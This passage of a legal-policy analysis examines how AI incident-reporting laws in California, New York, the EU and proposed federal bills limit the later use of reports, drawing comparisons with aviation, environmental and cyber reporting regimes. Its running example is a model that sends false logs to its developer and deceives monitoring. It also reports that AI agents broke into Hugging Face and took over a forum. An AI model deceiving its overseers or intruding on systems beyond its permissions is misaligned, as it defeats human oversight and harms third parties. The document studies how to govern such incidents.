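A competing bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would increase exposure by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports and sue over violations of the bill's reporting and transparency rules. Dozens of potential enforcers could therefore read a report that now goes to one office in each state.

| | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act |
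|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 7 days | 72 hours |
| Would the false logs be reportable? | Yes, if the Department of Commerce had designated the model | Yes, if they demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Limit on using the report in enforcement | Yes, with exceptions | None in the reporting section |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the reporting rules | $2 million per day | $1 million per day |
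| State reporting laws | Remain in force | Preempted if they impose "new substantive obligations" |

The FRONTIER Act's penalty would also apply to smaller frontier developers, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not penalize. The Act would require large developers to have an outside auditor check each year whether they followed their frameworks. The auditor would have to describe any material deviation and the reason for it, and the developer would send a redacted copy of the audit report to the participating attorneys general. The audit could therefore reveal the skipped test and the launch deadline even if the incident report mentioned neither.

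The preemption clause appears to cover existing state laws despite the word "new", because it bars states from enforcing the obligations it describes as well as adopting them. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law as targets. States would keep their generally applicable laws, so California could still bring a case like its lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack.

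By early December 2026, no federal statute had displaced the state reporting laws. The Trump administration had relied on an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

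Congress had made little progress either. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the first draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have preempted state laws for three years. The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23, sets no end date for preemption. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and no action since the bill was referred to committee. In mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Bills not passed before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced.

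Democrats will then control the House, and Trahan now favors "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws that protect the public more than the federal law does. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide which laws qualify. A state law granting use immunity would be hard to classify, because the immunity weakens enforcement in the hope of franker reports.

### Why a confidential report can still surface in a lawsuit

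A public-records exemption does not stop discovery, the process in which each side in a lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other. If the patient's family sues the developer for negligence, the family can ask for the developer's copy of each report. Both states' AI laws leave existing claims such as negligence intact.

In *Friedman v. Bache Halsey Stuart Shields* (1984), a federal appeals court held that a government document exempt from public disclosure is not automatically privileged in a lawsuit. A judge can limit who reads an incident report to protect trade secrets, but the claimant's lawyers would normally still see it.

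California courts recognize only privileges based on a statute or the constitution, and SB 53 creates none for incident reports. The closest privilege is the one for official information in section 1040 of the Evidence Code, which covers information that a public employee acquires in confidence. Unless another law forbids disclosure, the court weighs the need for secrecy against the need for the evidence. The privilege belongs to the public agency, so it could help OES resist a subpoena, but the developer could not use it to withhold its own copy.

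The hearsay rule generally excludes out-of-court statements at trial, but not a party's own statements when its opponent offers them. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2), the family could offer the developer's sentence "No outside expert tested the model" as evidence against the developer. A no-admission statement would not change this, because the rule covers any statement by an opposing party, whether or not it concedes fault. The developer could still dispute or explain the sentence.

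Only the developer's opponents can use this rule, so the developer could not rely on it to introduce a report stating that all safeguards had worked. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to let a railroad use a dead train engineer's account of an accident as an ordinary business record, because the railroad's business was running trains and the report's main use was in litigation. A developer might argue that its report is different because a safety law required it, but it would probably need its technical staff to testify as well.

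### Repairs and internal investigations

Federal Rule of Evidence 407 protects companies that fix a problem after an accident. If the developer starts testing every model after the patient's death, the family cannot use the new policy to prove negligence or a defect. But if the developer testifies that outside testing was not feasible, the family may use the later tests to contradict it.

The rule covers evidence of the repair but not of the facts that prompted it. In *Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous* (1992), a federal appeals court held that the rule did not exclude an analysis made after an accident. A court might therefore exclude the part of a European report that describes the new testing program but admit the part that describes the missing test. California's own rule is narrower, because the state's highest court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that it does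 not apply to strict product liability, where a claimant need not prove negligence.

Attorney-client privilege can protect some of the investigation behind a report. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the privilege covers what employees tell a company's lawyers so that the company can get legal advice. The underlying facts remain open to discovery, so the family could ask the engineer under oath whether the test took place, but it could not demand the lawyer's notes of an interview with the engineer.

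Courts disagree about whether to protect investigations that serve several purposes. In *In re Kellogg Brown & Root* (2014), a federal appeals court protected an internal inquiry because obtaining legal advice was one of its significant purposes, even though defense regulations required the company to have a compliance program. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach. The bank had claimed that the report was protected as material prepared for litigation, but the court found that the bank would have commissioned a similar report anyway. A root cause analysis under the European code looks more like Capital One's report, since a signatory must write one whether or not anyone sues.

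A developer also risks losing attorney-client privilege if it attaches its lawyer's findings to an incident report. In *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), the federal appeals court that covers California held that a company that voluntarily gives privileged documents to the government cannot then withhold them from opponents in private lawsuits. California's form does not require a lawyer's findings, so attaching them would be voluntary. Moran's bill would preserve the privilege for federal reports, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not address it.

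Attorney-client privilege is weaker in the EU than in the United States. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the Court of Justice held that it does not cover communications with in-house lawyers in the Commission's competition investigations. If the same rule applies under the AI Act, the Commission could obtain an in-house lawyer's memo that an American court would protect.

### European product liability

Directive 2024/2853, which updates the EU's rules on defective products, will give European claimants a stronger way to obtain evidence. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and manufacturers can be liable even if they were not negligent. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026.

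If the hospital is in France, the patient's family must first present enough facts and evidence to make its claim plausible. The court can then order the developer under Article 9 to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. That could include its incident reports and root cause analysis, though the court must consider trade secrets. The AI Act's confidentiality rules restrict what officials may reveal, but they do not give the developer a general right to withhold its own documents from a court.

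Refusing could cost the developer the case. Article 10 requires the court to presume a defect in any of these situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered;
- the claimant shows that the product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm suffered;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

A report revealing the missing test would not necessarily trigger the second presumption. The developer promised the test in its own framework, and the code of practice is voluntary, so the family would have to show that skipping the test also broke a mandatory safety requirement. Article 55's duty to mitigate systemic risks is mandatory, but courts have not yet decided whether it is a product safety requirement for this purpose. The developer can rebut any of the presumptions with evidence that its product was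 not defective.

The family must also identify the defective product. If the developer used the model only internally, the product that reached the hospital was the faulty update. The missing test would then help explain how the defect arose, but the family would not need it to prove that the update was defective.

Europe also treats later repairs differently. A court assessing a defect must take account of recalls and other safety interventions, including the manufacturer's own, although an intervention does not by itself create a presumption of defectiveness. Under the directive, a product is not defective merely because a better version or an update later becomes available.

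### What investors must be told

A developer listed on an American stock exchange may have to publicly disclose an incident it reported to OES in confidence. Item 1.05 of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Form 8-K requires a company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The U.S. Attorney General can allow a delay for national security or public safety, but a state public-records exemption does not extend the deadline. The false logs might count as a cybersecurity incident if they compromised the company's own systems, but a chatbot's harmful answer probably would not.

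Companies have no general duty to disclose everything investors would like to know. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the main rule against misleading investors, but half-truths can. A developer may be telling a half-truth if it warns investors that its models "could" deceive its monitoring after telling New York that one did.

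Alphabet, Google's parent company, faced a similar claim after telling investors that its risks had not materially changed, although it had discovered a flaw that exposed users' data on its Google+ social network. Staff had warned in an internal memo that disclosing the flaw would attract regulators' attention. In 2021, a federal appeals court allowed investors to pursue part of their case. An AI developer's dated incident report could provide similar evidence of what the company knew when it next wrote to its shareholders.

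## Clauses that limit later use in other reporting laws

People also report their own failures under laws on oil spills, aviation, data breaches and cyberattacks, and several of these laws restrict what the government may do with the reports. All the clauses described here predate the EU's adoption of the AI Act in 2024 and the passage of the California and New York laws in 2025, so drafters in all three places could have copied their wording. Courts have tested some of that wording, mainly in spill and aviation cases.

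### NIS2: filing alone cannot increase liability

The European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022), or NIS2, requires organizations that provide essential or important services, such as power companies and hospitals, to report significant cyber incidents. Under Article 23(1), "the mere act of notification" cannot increase the reporting organization's liability. The clause protects companies and has no exceptions, but the word "mere" makes it weak. If a hospital reports that intruders entered through an account without multifactor authentication, the authority may not punish it for reporting, but may still fine it for the weak login and cite the report as evidence.

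A company could argue for a broader reading, in which reporting increases its liability if the authority would never have discovered the weak login on its own. The authority could answer that the weak login created the liability and the report only revealed it. The authority probably has the better argument, because the broader reading does not account for the word "mere".

Organizations that report voluntarily get slightly more protection. Under Article 30, the European Union bars authorities from imposing additional obligations on them because they reported, though authorities may still investigate and prosecute crimes.

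Under Article 23(1) of NIS2, the mere act of notifying does not expose an entity to increased liability. The EU adopted the AI Act about 18 months after NIS2 but did not include that provision in it. Providers of general-purpose models have only the Commission's assurance, which is not in the Act, that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### The EPA audit policy: a discount for volunteers

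The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations of environmental law. Under its audit policy, revised in 2000, a penalty consists of the money the company gained by breaking the law and an amount based on the seriousness of the violation. The EPA waives the amount for seriousness if the company meets nine conditions. It reduces that amount by 75% if the company meets all of them except finding the violation through a systematic audit or compliance program. The EPA can still collect the money the company gained.

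For example, a factory saves $200,000 by neglecting a filter and would normally owe another $500,000 for the seriousness of the violation. If it meets all nine conditions, it pays $200,000. If it found the problem by chance but meets the other eight, it pays $325,000.

The company must generally report the violation within 21 days of discovering it and correct it within 60. The discount is not available for violations that caused serious actual harm. It also excludes violations found through legally required monitoring, because the EPA does not want to reward a company for finding what it already had to look for.

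The exclusion for required monitoring would make a similar policy much less useful to AI developers. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own incident procedures, so a developer that found the skipped test while investigating the false logs might lose the discount because legally required work had revealed the violation. The developer would have a stronger claim if an ordinary internal audit had found that the test had been skipped a month before the model sent any false logs.

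The EPA's audit policy is guidance, not law, so the agency can change it without Congress. A leniency policy from California's Attorney General would be just as easy to withdraw.

### The Clean Water Act: spill notices in criminal cases

Under the Clean Water Act, a person in charge of a vessel or facility must immediately tell the federal government about certain spills of oil or hazardous substances. Failing to do so is a crime that carries up to five years in prison. In return, the notice "shall not be used against any such natural person in any criminal case", except a prosecution for perjury or a false statement. A barge captain who gives notice therefore has use immunity in criminal cases, but the company that owns the barge does not. The clause protects neither from civil penalties.

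The clause was once much stronger. The earlier wording, which the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in *United States v. Ward* (1980), also gave derivative-use immunity by barring the use of "information obtained by the exploitation of such notification". In 1990, the year after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, Congress deleted those words and inserted "natural" before "person", so the clause no longer protected companies.

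Companies had won protection under the earlier wording. In *United States v. Mobil Oil Corporation* (reproduced on OpenJurist), prosecutors conceded that they had obtained their facts by following up on Mobil's notice, but argued that the clause did not cover a corporate owner. A federal appeals court ruled for Mobil in 1972.

Companies lost when they tried to extend the clause to civil penalties. In *LeBeouf* (1976), available on Justia, a federal appeals court reversed two rulings that the clause covered any penalty "criminal in nature". In *United States v. Allied Towing Corporation*, available on OpenJurist, a company that admitted every spill made the same argument and lost. In *Ward*, an Oklahoma oil operator reported a spill and received a $500 penalty. The Supreme Court held that the penalty was civil, so the Fifth Amendment privilege did not apply.

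The prosecution of Joseph Hazelwood, captain of the *Exxon Valdez*, tested the bar on derived evidence. Hazelwood had radioed the Coast Guard that his ship was aground and leaking oil. A jury convicted him of negligently discharging oil, but a state appeals court threw out the conviction because of the immunity. In 1993, Alaska's supreme court reversed that decision and allowed evidence that investigators would inevitably have found without his report.

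An exception for inevitable discovery would probably matter less for AI incidents than for tanker leaks. Other people would soon notice a leak, but false logs inside a company's systems could stay hidden for years, so a state would find it hard to prove that it would have discovered them anyway.

Copying the current clause into SB 53 or the RAISE Act would give developers almost no protection, because they are companies and the penalties are civil. Congress has also used this narrow design in the U.S. Code's *Requirement to notify Coast Guard of release of objects*, which bars the use of an individual's notice against that individual in a criminal case, with the same exception for perjury and false statements.

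### Aviation: protection with exceptions for serious fault

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can fine pilots and suspend their licenses, but it has arranged for NASA to receive their voluntary safety reports. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a policy circular, explains that NASA removes identifying details before it shares what it has learned. NASA also returns the part of the form with the reporter's name, which serves as a receipt.

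Under 14 CFR 91.25, a binding regulation, the FAA will not use reports submitted to NASA under the Aviation Safety Reporting Program, "or information derived therefrom", in any enforcement action. The regulation does not limit this protection to individuals, although most of the FAA's circular on the program is about people such as pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics. The program excludes accidents and criminal offenses, and NASA forwards reports of them with the names attached.

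If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still act, but the reporter may escape punishment. The FAA may find that a violation occurred, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a certificate if all of these conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA had not found the person in violation in the previous five years;
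- the person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

In *Ferguson v. National Transportation Safety Board* (1982), a federal appeals court interpreted the first condition in the case of an airline captain who had landed a Boeing 737 at the wrong airport in Wyoming. The court held that reckless conduct is not inadvertent, so the FAA could suspend his license. It explained that a person who turns suddenly and spills a cup of coffee acts inadvertently, but a person who leaves the cup on the edge of a table does not.

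On that reasoning, a developer could qualify for a similar waiver if it missed its outside test because someone misread a calendar, but not if it skipped the test to meet a launch date.

The accident exclusion would be a larger obstacle for AI developers. Three of the four events that California and New York list require harm, so a law with a similar exclusion could protect only reports made under the deception clause. The developer could safely report the skipped test if the false logs hurt nobody, but not if they led to a patient's death.

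The EU's aviation law, Regulation 376/2014, covers mandatory reports too. Pilots and other aviation workers must report certain occurrences, generally within 72 hours. Article 16 bars member states from starting proceedings over unpremeditated or inadvertent violations that they learn of only through a report, though national criminal law still applies. The article also bars using a report in administrative or disciplinary proceedings against the person who filed it or anyone it mentions.

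These protections do not apply to willful misconduct, or to a severe and obvious disregard of risk that causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises aviation safety. A manager who knowingly skipped a safety check might fall under either exception.

Article 16 protects individuals, but Article 15 is broader and prohibits authorities from using information about occurrences to attribute blame or liability, or for any purpose except aviation safety. An airline could rely on Article 15 even though it cannot claim the protection Article 16 gives employees. In *RTL Nederland* (2024), which concerned confidentiality rather than penalties, the EU's Court of Justice applied the regulation's confidentiality rules strictly and refused broadcasters access to reports connected with the shooting down of Flight MH17 over Ukraine.

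### German data-protection law: use only with consent

Under the GDPR, an organization that loses control of personal data must generally notify the data protection authority within 72 hours. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act limits how the state can use that notification. According to a translation by DATUREX, a data protection consultancy, section 43(4) allows its use in proceedings for an administrative fine only "with the consent of the person obliged to notify". Section 42(4) applies the same rule to criminal proceedings, and both sections also protect certain relatives of that person (DATUREX).

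This clause is much closer to what an AI developer would want. It protects companies, because the duty to notify falls on the organization that controls the data. It covers fines as well as prosecutions, and has no exception for gross negligence or serious harm. A company can also consent to the use of its notification when that helps its case, for instance by showing that it acted quickly.

The authority may still use the notification to order the company to fix its security, and it can seek a fine based on evidence from a customer's complaint. It is less clear whether the authority may use the notification to find evidence in the company's own records. The English text refers only to the notification, which suggests use immunity. But the German text uses the verb *verwendet* ("used"), which also appears in a clause of German insolvency law that protects what debtors must disclose. Its drafters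 chose the word to stop investigators from using a disclosure as a lead. If courts read the data-protection clause the same way, it provides derivative-use immunity.

German lawyers have also disputed whether a member state may restrict GDPR fines like this. A state that copied the clause for reports under Article 73 of the AI Act could expect a similar dispute.

### CIRCIA: limits on regulators and courts

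The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require many American companies to report major cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The U.S. Code section *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government* limits how others may use those reports in two ways.

The first limit bars federal, state, local and tribal governments from regulating a company, or bringing an enforcement action against it, with information they obtained "solely through reporting directly to the Agency". The limit does not apply to a regulator that expressly lets companies satisfy its own reporting rules by filing with CISA. For example, if a banking regulator accepted CISA reports in place of its own, it could use them to enforce its rules.

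The second limit bars any court or regulatory body in the United States from admitting the report as evidence, and bars opponents in a lawsuit from obtaining it through discovery. It also covers drafts and other records that the company created for the "sole purpose" of preparing the report. It does not cover ordinary security logs and emails, even if the company consulted them when it wrote the report.

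Under CIRCIA, officials may still use a report to respond to a specific threat of death or serious harm, to develop new cybersecurity regulations, or to prosecute "an offense arising out of a cyber incident". That phrase most naturally refers to the hackers' crimes, but the clause does not specify whose offense it must be.

A company that ignores its duty to report loses much of this protection. If CISA has to subpoena information about the incident, it may give the answers to prosecutors and regulators, who can use them against the company.

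The mandatory reporting rules are not yet in force. CISA proposed them in April 2024, missed an October 2025 deadline to finish them, and sent a final version to the White House on October 1, 2026. The review was still pending on November 10, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). The government has not published the final text, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA, so courts have not had a chance to apply these limits to a company's mandatory report.

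The U.S. Supreme Court interpreted a similar limit on evidence in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003). The case concerned a federal highway law that keeps certain safety data out of court so that local governments will identify dangerous roads candidly. A man whose wife had died at an intersection in Washington State sought the county's accident records. The Court upheld the law, even for lawsuits in state courts, but held that it protected only information that an agency had compiled or collected for the federal safety program, not reports that the sheriff had collected for law enforcement. CIRCIA's "sole purpose" wording should lead to a similar division between the report and the records behind it.

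### How the AI laws compare

The table runs roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Rule | Does it protect companies? | What it limits | What an enforcer may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | Public access to the report | Use the whole report to seek a penalty |
| RAISE Act | Yes | Public access to the report | Use the whole report to seek a penalty |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Yes | Treating the filing as an admission | Use every fact in the report |
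| NIS2, Article 23(1) | Yes | Increasing liability because of the filing | Use every fact in the report |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Yes | No use barred, but notifying an infringement may lower the fine | Prove the violation from the report; no discount is guaranteed |
| EPA audit policy | Yes | The part of the penalty for seriousness | Collect the company's gain; refuse a discount if required monitoring revealed the violation |
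| Clean Water Act | No | Criminal use of the notice | Impose civil penalties; follow up the notice |
| EU Regulation 376/2014 | Mainly individuals | Proceedings over inadvertent violations; use of the report in administrative and disciplinary cases | Act on willful misconduct or gross disregard of safety; apply criminal law |
| 14 CFR 91.25 | Not limited to individuals | FAA enforcement based on the report or derived evidence | Act on accidents, crimes and evidence from other sources |
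| German data-protection law | Yes | Use of the notification in fine and criminal cases without consent | Order a fix; use evidence from other sources |
| CIRCIA | Yes | Enforcement based solely on the report; its use in court | Use records that the company did not create solely for the report |

The ranking depends partly on what a company fears. The FAA's regulation clearly bars derived evidence, and CIRCIA does not clearly do so. However, the FAA's regulation binds only one agency and covers voluntary reports. CIRCIA also protects companies from private claimants.

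All four AI regimes fall in the top half of the table, and none of them bars an enforcer from using the facts in a report. The seriousness of the events covered does not fully explain the difference from the other laws, because CIRCIA covers attacks on critical infrastructure and the German clause applies to data breaches of any size.

### Adding CIRCIA's wording to SB 53

CIRCIA is the most useful model for California because it covers both companies and civil enforcement. Adapted to SB 53, its two limits might read:

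> No state or local agency may use information about a critical safety incident, obtained solely through a developer's report to the Office of Emergency Services, to bring an enforcement action against that developer. Neither the report nor any record made solely to prepare it is admissible or discoverable in any proceeding.

The next table shows what each phrase would change for the developer that skipped its outside test and disclosed this in its report.

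| Phrase | What it would change | What the Attorney General could still do |
|---|---|---|
| "No state or local agency" | The Attorney General could not rely on the report, and neither could a city attorney | Nothing would restrict New York, the federal government or the AI Office |
| "information about a critical safety incident" | It would cover the skipped test if the test helps explain the incident | Use an admission about an unrelated violation |
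| "obtained solely through a developer's report" | The Attorney General could not base a case on the report alone | Use the same fact if an engineer or another company supplied it |
| "to bring an enforcement action" | It would bar suits for penalties under SB 53 and the Unfair Competition Law | Use the report to warn the public or coordinate an emergency response |
| "any record made solely to prepare it" | It would protect drafts and notes for the report | Obtain testing records, system logs and emails |
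| "admissible or discoverable in any proceeding" | A patient's family could not obtain the report or show it to a jury | Question witnesses about the underlying facts |

The draft omits CIRCIA's exception that lifts the limit on later use for a regulator that lets companies meet its reporting rules by filing with CISA. The omission is deliberate. California developers comply with the state's own law by reporting to OES, so copying the exception could cancel the protection in every case.

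If California limited the later use of SB 53 reports without any exception, a developer could falsely report that an outside expert had tested the model, and the state could not use the report to prove the lie. The Clean Water Act deals with this problem by allowing prosecutions for false statements. SB 53 would need a broader exception that also lets the Attorney General use a report to show that it was late or omitted required information.

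#### Evidence from another source

The clause is hardest to apply when the Attorney General reads the report and then demands the developer's testing records. Those records come from the company's files, so the Attorney General probably did not obtain them "solely through" the report. On that reading, the clause provides only use immunity, and the empty testing records could prove the violation. The developer would argue that the Attorney General knew to ask for them only because of the report.

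The Legislature could settle this by adding the FAA's words, "or information derived therefrom", which would give the developer derivative-use immunity. If the report was the Attorney General's only lead, the testing records would be inadmissible and the state would probably have no case. The Attorney General could still use independent evidence from an engineer, but if the engineer came forward after the developer filed, the result would depend on whether the report had prompted the engineer to do so.

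The law should also specify who has to prove where the evidence came from. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court put that burden on prosecutors when the defendant had been compelled to testify under immunity. The burden can be very hard to meet. Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, testified to Congress under immunity on national television. In 1990, a federal appeals court set aside his convictions because the trial judge had not adequately checked whether his testimony had influenced the witnesses against him.

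The lawyers who enforce SB 53 would face the same difficulty if OES sent them a full incident report, because they could not easily prove later that they had ignored it. OES could instead tell them only which developer had filed, when it filed and what type of incident it reported, unless an emergency required more. The Attorney General could then check whether a developer had reported an incident, but would not learn about the skipped test.

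#### Victims and criminal trials

Banning the report from "any proceeding" might prevent the family of a patient who died from learning why the developer skipped the test, especially if the only clear explanation is in the report. California could avoid this by limiting the second sentence to cases brought by the government. The developer would then face less risk of a state penalty for a candid report, but the family's lawyers could still use the report.

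The ban would also be harder to enact if it covered criminal trials. Since 1982, California's constitution has required a two-thirds vote in each house of the Legislature for a new law that excludes relevant evidence from a criminal proceeding. A clause limited to civil cases would need only an ordinary majority and would cover every penalty in SB 53.

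## Whether exposure discourages reporting

When a law limits how an incident report can be used against the developer that filed it, the state gives up some penalties. Legislators who accept this expect more reports in return, or franker ones. Whether they get them depends on what a developer would lose by reporting and by staying silent.

### The cost of reporting and the cost of silence

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models how someone who has already done harm decides whether to confess. Confessing brings a fixed sanction, while keeping quiet brings a larger one, but only if the authority examines that person. If the larger sanction is $100,000 and the chance of examination is one in four, silence costs $25,000 on average, so the person will confess only if the fixed sanction is $25,000 or less.

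The AI laws need a slightly different version, because a report does not always lead to a penalty and because silence is itself a violation. Four quantities matter:

- p, the chance that the authorities discover an incident the developer did not report, along with the violations behind it;
- V, the total penalty for those underlying violations;
- R, the penalty for not reporting;
- q, the chance that a report leads to the penalty V.

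Reporting costs qV on average and silence costs p(V + R), so reporting costs less when p is greater than qV/(V + R).

If every penalty is at its maximum and a report always leads to one (q = 1), the developer that skipped its outside test would pay $1 million in California for the missing test if it reports. It would pay $2 million if it stays silent and the state finds out, so reporting has the lower expected cost only if the chance of discovery is above 0.5. If the developer also published a false statement that the test took place and never sent the state a required risk summary, it would pay $3 million if it reports and $4 million if its silence is discovered, which raises the threshold to 0.75.

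New York's higher maximum for later violations can change the result. If the state counts violations in sequence, with the failure to report last, one underlying violation costs $1 million and failing to report it adds $3 million, so the threshold is 0.25. Three underlying violations cost $7 million and failing to report brings the total to $10 million, so the threshold is 0.70. If the higher maximum applies only after an earlier penalty, New York's thresholds are the same as California's.

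The threshold rises with the number of violations because the penalty for not reporting stays the same while the penalties a developer risks by reporting increase. With 10 underlying violations in California, the threshold would be 0.91. Developers with the most violations therefore have the most to gain from not reporting.

Real penalties may be far below the maximum, but the thresholds change only if the ratio between the penalties changes. If a court fined the developer $200,000 for the missing test and $1 million for concealing the incident, the threshold would drop to 0.17. If it instead imposed the full $1 million for the test and $100,000 for the missing report, which it treated as a paperwork lapse, the threshold would be 0.91. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public, so developers have little basis for predicting what a court would impose.

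Kaplow and Shavell propose that people who report a violation should pay slightly less than silence would cost them on average. If the chance of discovery in the one-violation California case is 0.3, silence costs $600,000 on average, so a discount of just over 40% would make reporting cheaper. The developer would still expect to pay about as much as before, so it would have the same reason to run the test, and the state would save the cost of finding the violation. The discount should shrink as the authorities gather evidence. Neither California nor New York promises a discount, and Kaplow and Shavell observed that real discounts are often too small to induce people to report.

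### How immunity changes the calculation

Even without immunity, q is probably below 1 in California, because the Office of Emergency Services (OES) may never send the report to the Attorney General. The developer can lower q further by not mentioning the missing test, which the state form does not ask about. If such a report had a 20% chance of leading to a penalty for the missing test, filing it would cost less on average than staying silent whenever the chance of discovery was above 10%.

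In California and New York, exposure is more likely to make developers leave detail out of their reports than to stop them from filing. Signatories to the European code have less room to omit detail because they must give the AI Office a root cause analysis.

Use immunity lowers q by preventing the report itself from being used as evidence. How much it lowers q depends on the company's other records. If an investigator could still prove the violations from those records half the time, q would be 0.5 and every threshold would halve. In the skipped-test case, q might stay close to 1, because the empty testing records prove the violation almost as well as the report does.

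| Case, at maximum penalties | Threshold if q = 1 | If q = 0.5 | If q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, one underlying violation | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| California, three | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| New York, one, counted in sequence | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| New York, three, counted in sequence | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.14 |

Derivative-use immunity has a stronger effect. The state can use only evidence that would have come to light without the report, so q is roughly equal to p. The expected penalty is then pV for reporting and p(V + R) for silence, which is higher as long as there is some penalty for not reporting. A developer that trusts the immunity should therefore report, however unlikely discovery is. But a developer might not trust it, since an investigator who has read the report knows where to look and may find a source that seems independent.

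### Lawsuits, reputation and European fines

A large frontier developer has more than $500 million in revenue, so a $1 million penalty is a small part of what an incident could cost it. Suppose that reporting adds an average of $20 million in lawsuits and lost business, and that staying silent adds $60 million if the incident is discovered, because customers and juries punish a cover-up. In California, with one underlying violation, the total is $21 million for reporting and $62 million for discovered silence, so reporting costs less on average if the chance of discovery is above 0.34. With three violations, that threshold rises only to 0.36, so the state penalties hardly affect the choice.

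These amounts are invented, but they illustrate how different protections compare. If California completely waived its own penalty for developers that report, the threshold would fall only from 0.34 to 0.32. If confidentiality instead cut the private cost of reporting from $20 million to $2 million, the threshold would fall to 0.05. A public-records exemption does not restrain the enforcer, but it may encourage reporting more than immunity from a small fine would. Its value depends on the report staying secret, and a patient's family could still obtain the developer's copy in a lawsuit.

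European fines are large enough to matter by themselves. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million. If the Commission can impose that amount separately for the underlying violation and for the failure to report, the threshold probability of discovery is 0.5, as in California. If one ceiling covers both and the underlying violation already reaches it, the company would pay no more for staying silent than for reporting, even if discovery were certain. Most fines would probably be well below the ceiling, so the Commission could still add a fine for failing to report.

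Providers that report to national authorities may face lower penalties for not reporting, because each member state sets its own. If a country's maximum were €5 million and the underlying violation could cost €300 million, the threshold would be 0.98.

### What raises the chance of discovery

An incident with a victim is hard to hide. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) recounts that OpenAI realized its agents had broken into Hugging Face only after Hugging Face announced the attack. The press revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki forum, and the company's leaders had reportedly known for weeks. But a model that sends false logs to its developer may leave no trace outside the company. Incidents under the deception clause are therefore the least likely to be discovered.

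For incidents inside a company, discovery depends largely on how many people know. If 20 employees know about the false logs and each independently has a 3% chance of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one does is 46%, just below California's threshold for one violation and well above New York's. With 50 employees, the chance is 78%. In practice employees' decisions are not independent, because a resignation can prompt colleagues to speak or a dismissal can silence them. Even so, the calculation shows why whistleblower protection, which makes each employee more likely to speak, can make companies more willing to report.

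Outside testers also raise the chance of discovery, because they keep their own records and do not work for the developer. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting flaws in AI systems, discusses safe harbors that shield researchers from legal risk when they report vulnerabilities in good faith. These protections make it riskier for the developer not to report, without excusing any violation. The voluntary user reports that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended could have a similar effect.

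Extra reporting channels can add to what a central system collects, as they do in aviation. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study estimating that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. One central system supplied most of the reports, but at least 10 others contributed. Ordinary users may add less. In a European Commission poll also cited there, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time and a government agency only 10% of the time.

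### Deciding that there is nothing to report

A developer can avoid the choice between confessing and breaking the law by concluding that the event was not reportable. This is easiest under the deception clause in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which requires the developer itself to judge whether catastrophic risk has materially increased. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that this clause determines whether an event that has not yet caused harm is reportable at all. They also ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model spreads across many deployments. The laws leave both questions open, so a developer could treat 30 small failures as 30 events, none of which is serious enough to report.

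The expected penalty for silence is lower if the developer has a defensible argument that the definition didn't require it to report. Suppose that, if the state discovered the false logs, there would be only a 30% chance of a court agreeing that the developer had to report them. In the one-violation case, California's threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.77 and New York's from 0.25 to 0.53. The missing test is a violation either way, so the argument protects the developer only against the penalty for silence, which was meant to make it report.

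Carmakers have used vague definitions in this way. Wei and Heim recount that when American safety rules did not make clear which defect documents manufacturers had to turn over, the companies denied that defects existed, gave the regulator confusing answers, and denied that the problems concerned safety. One company later recalled its cars for the same problems the regulator had identified.

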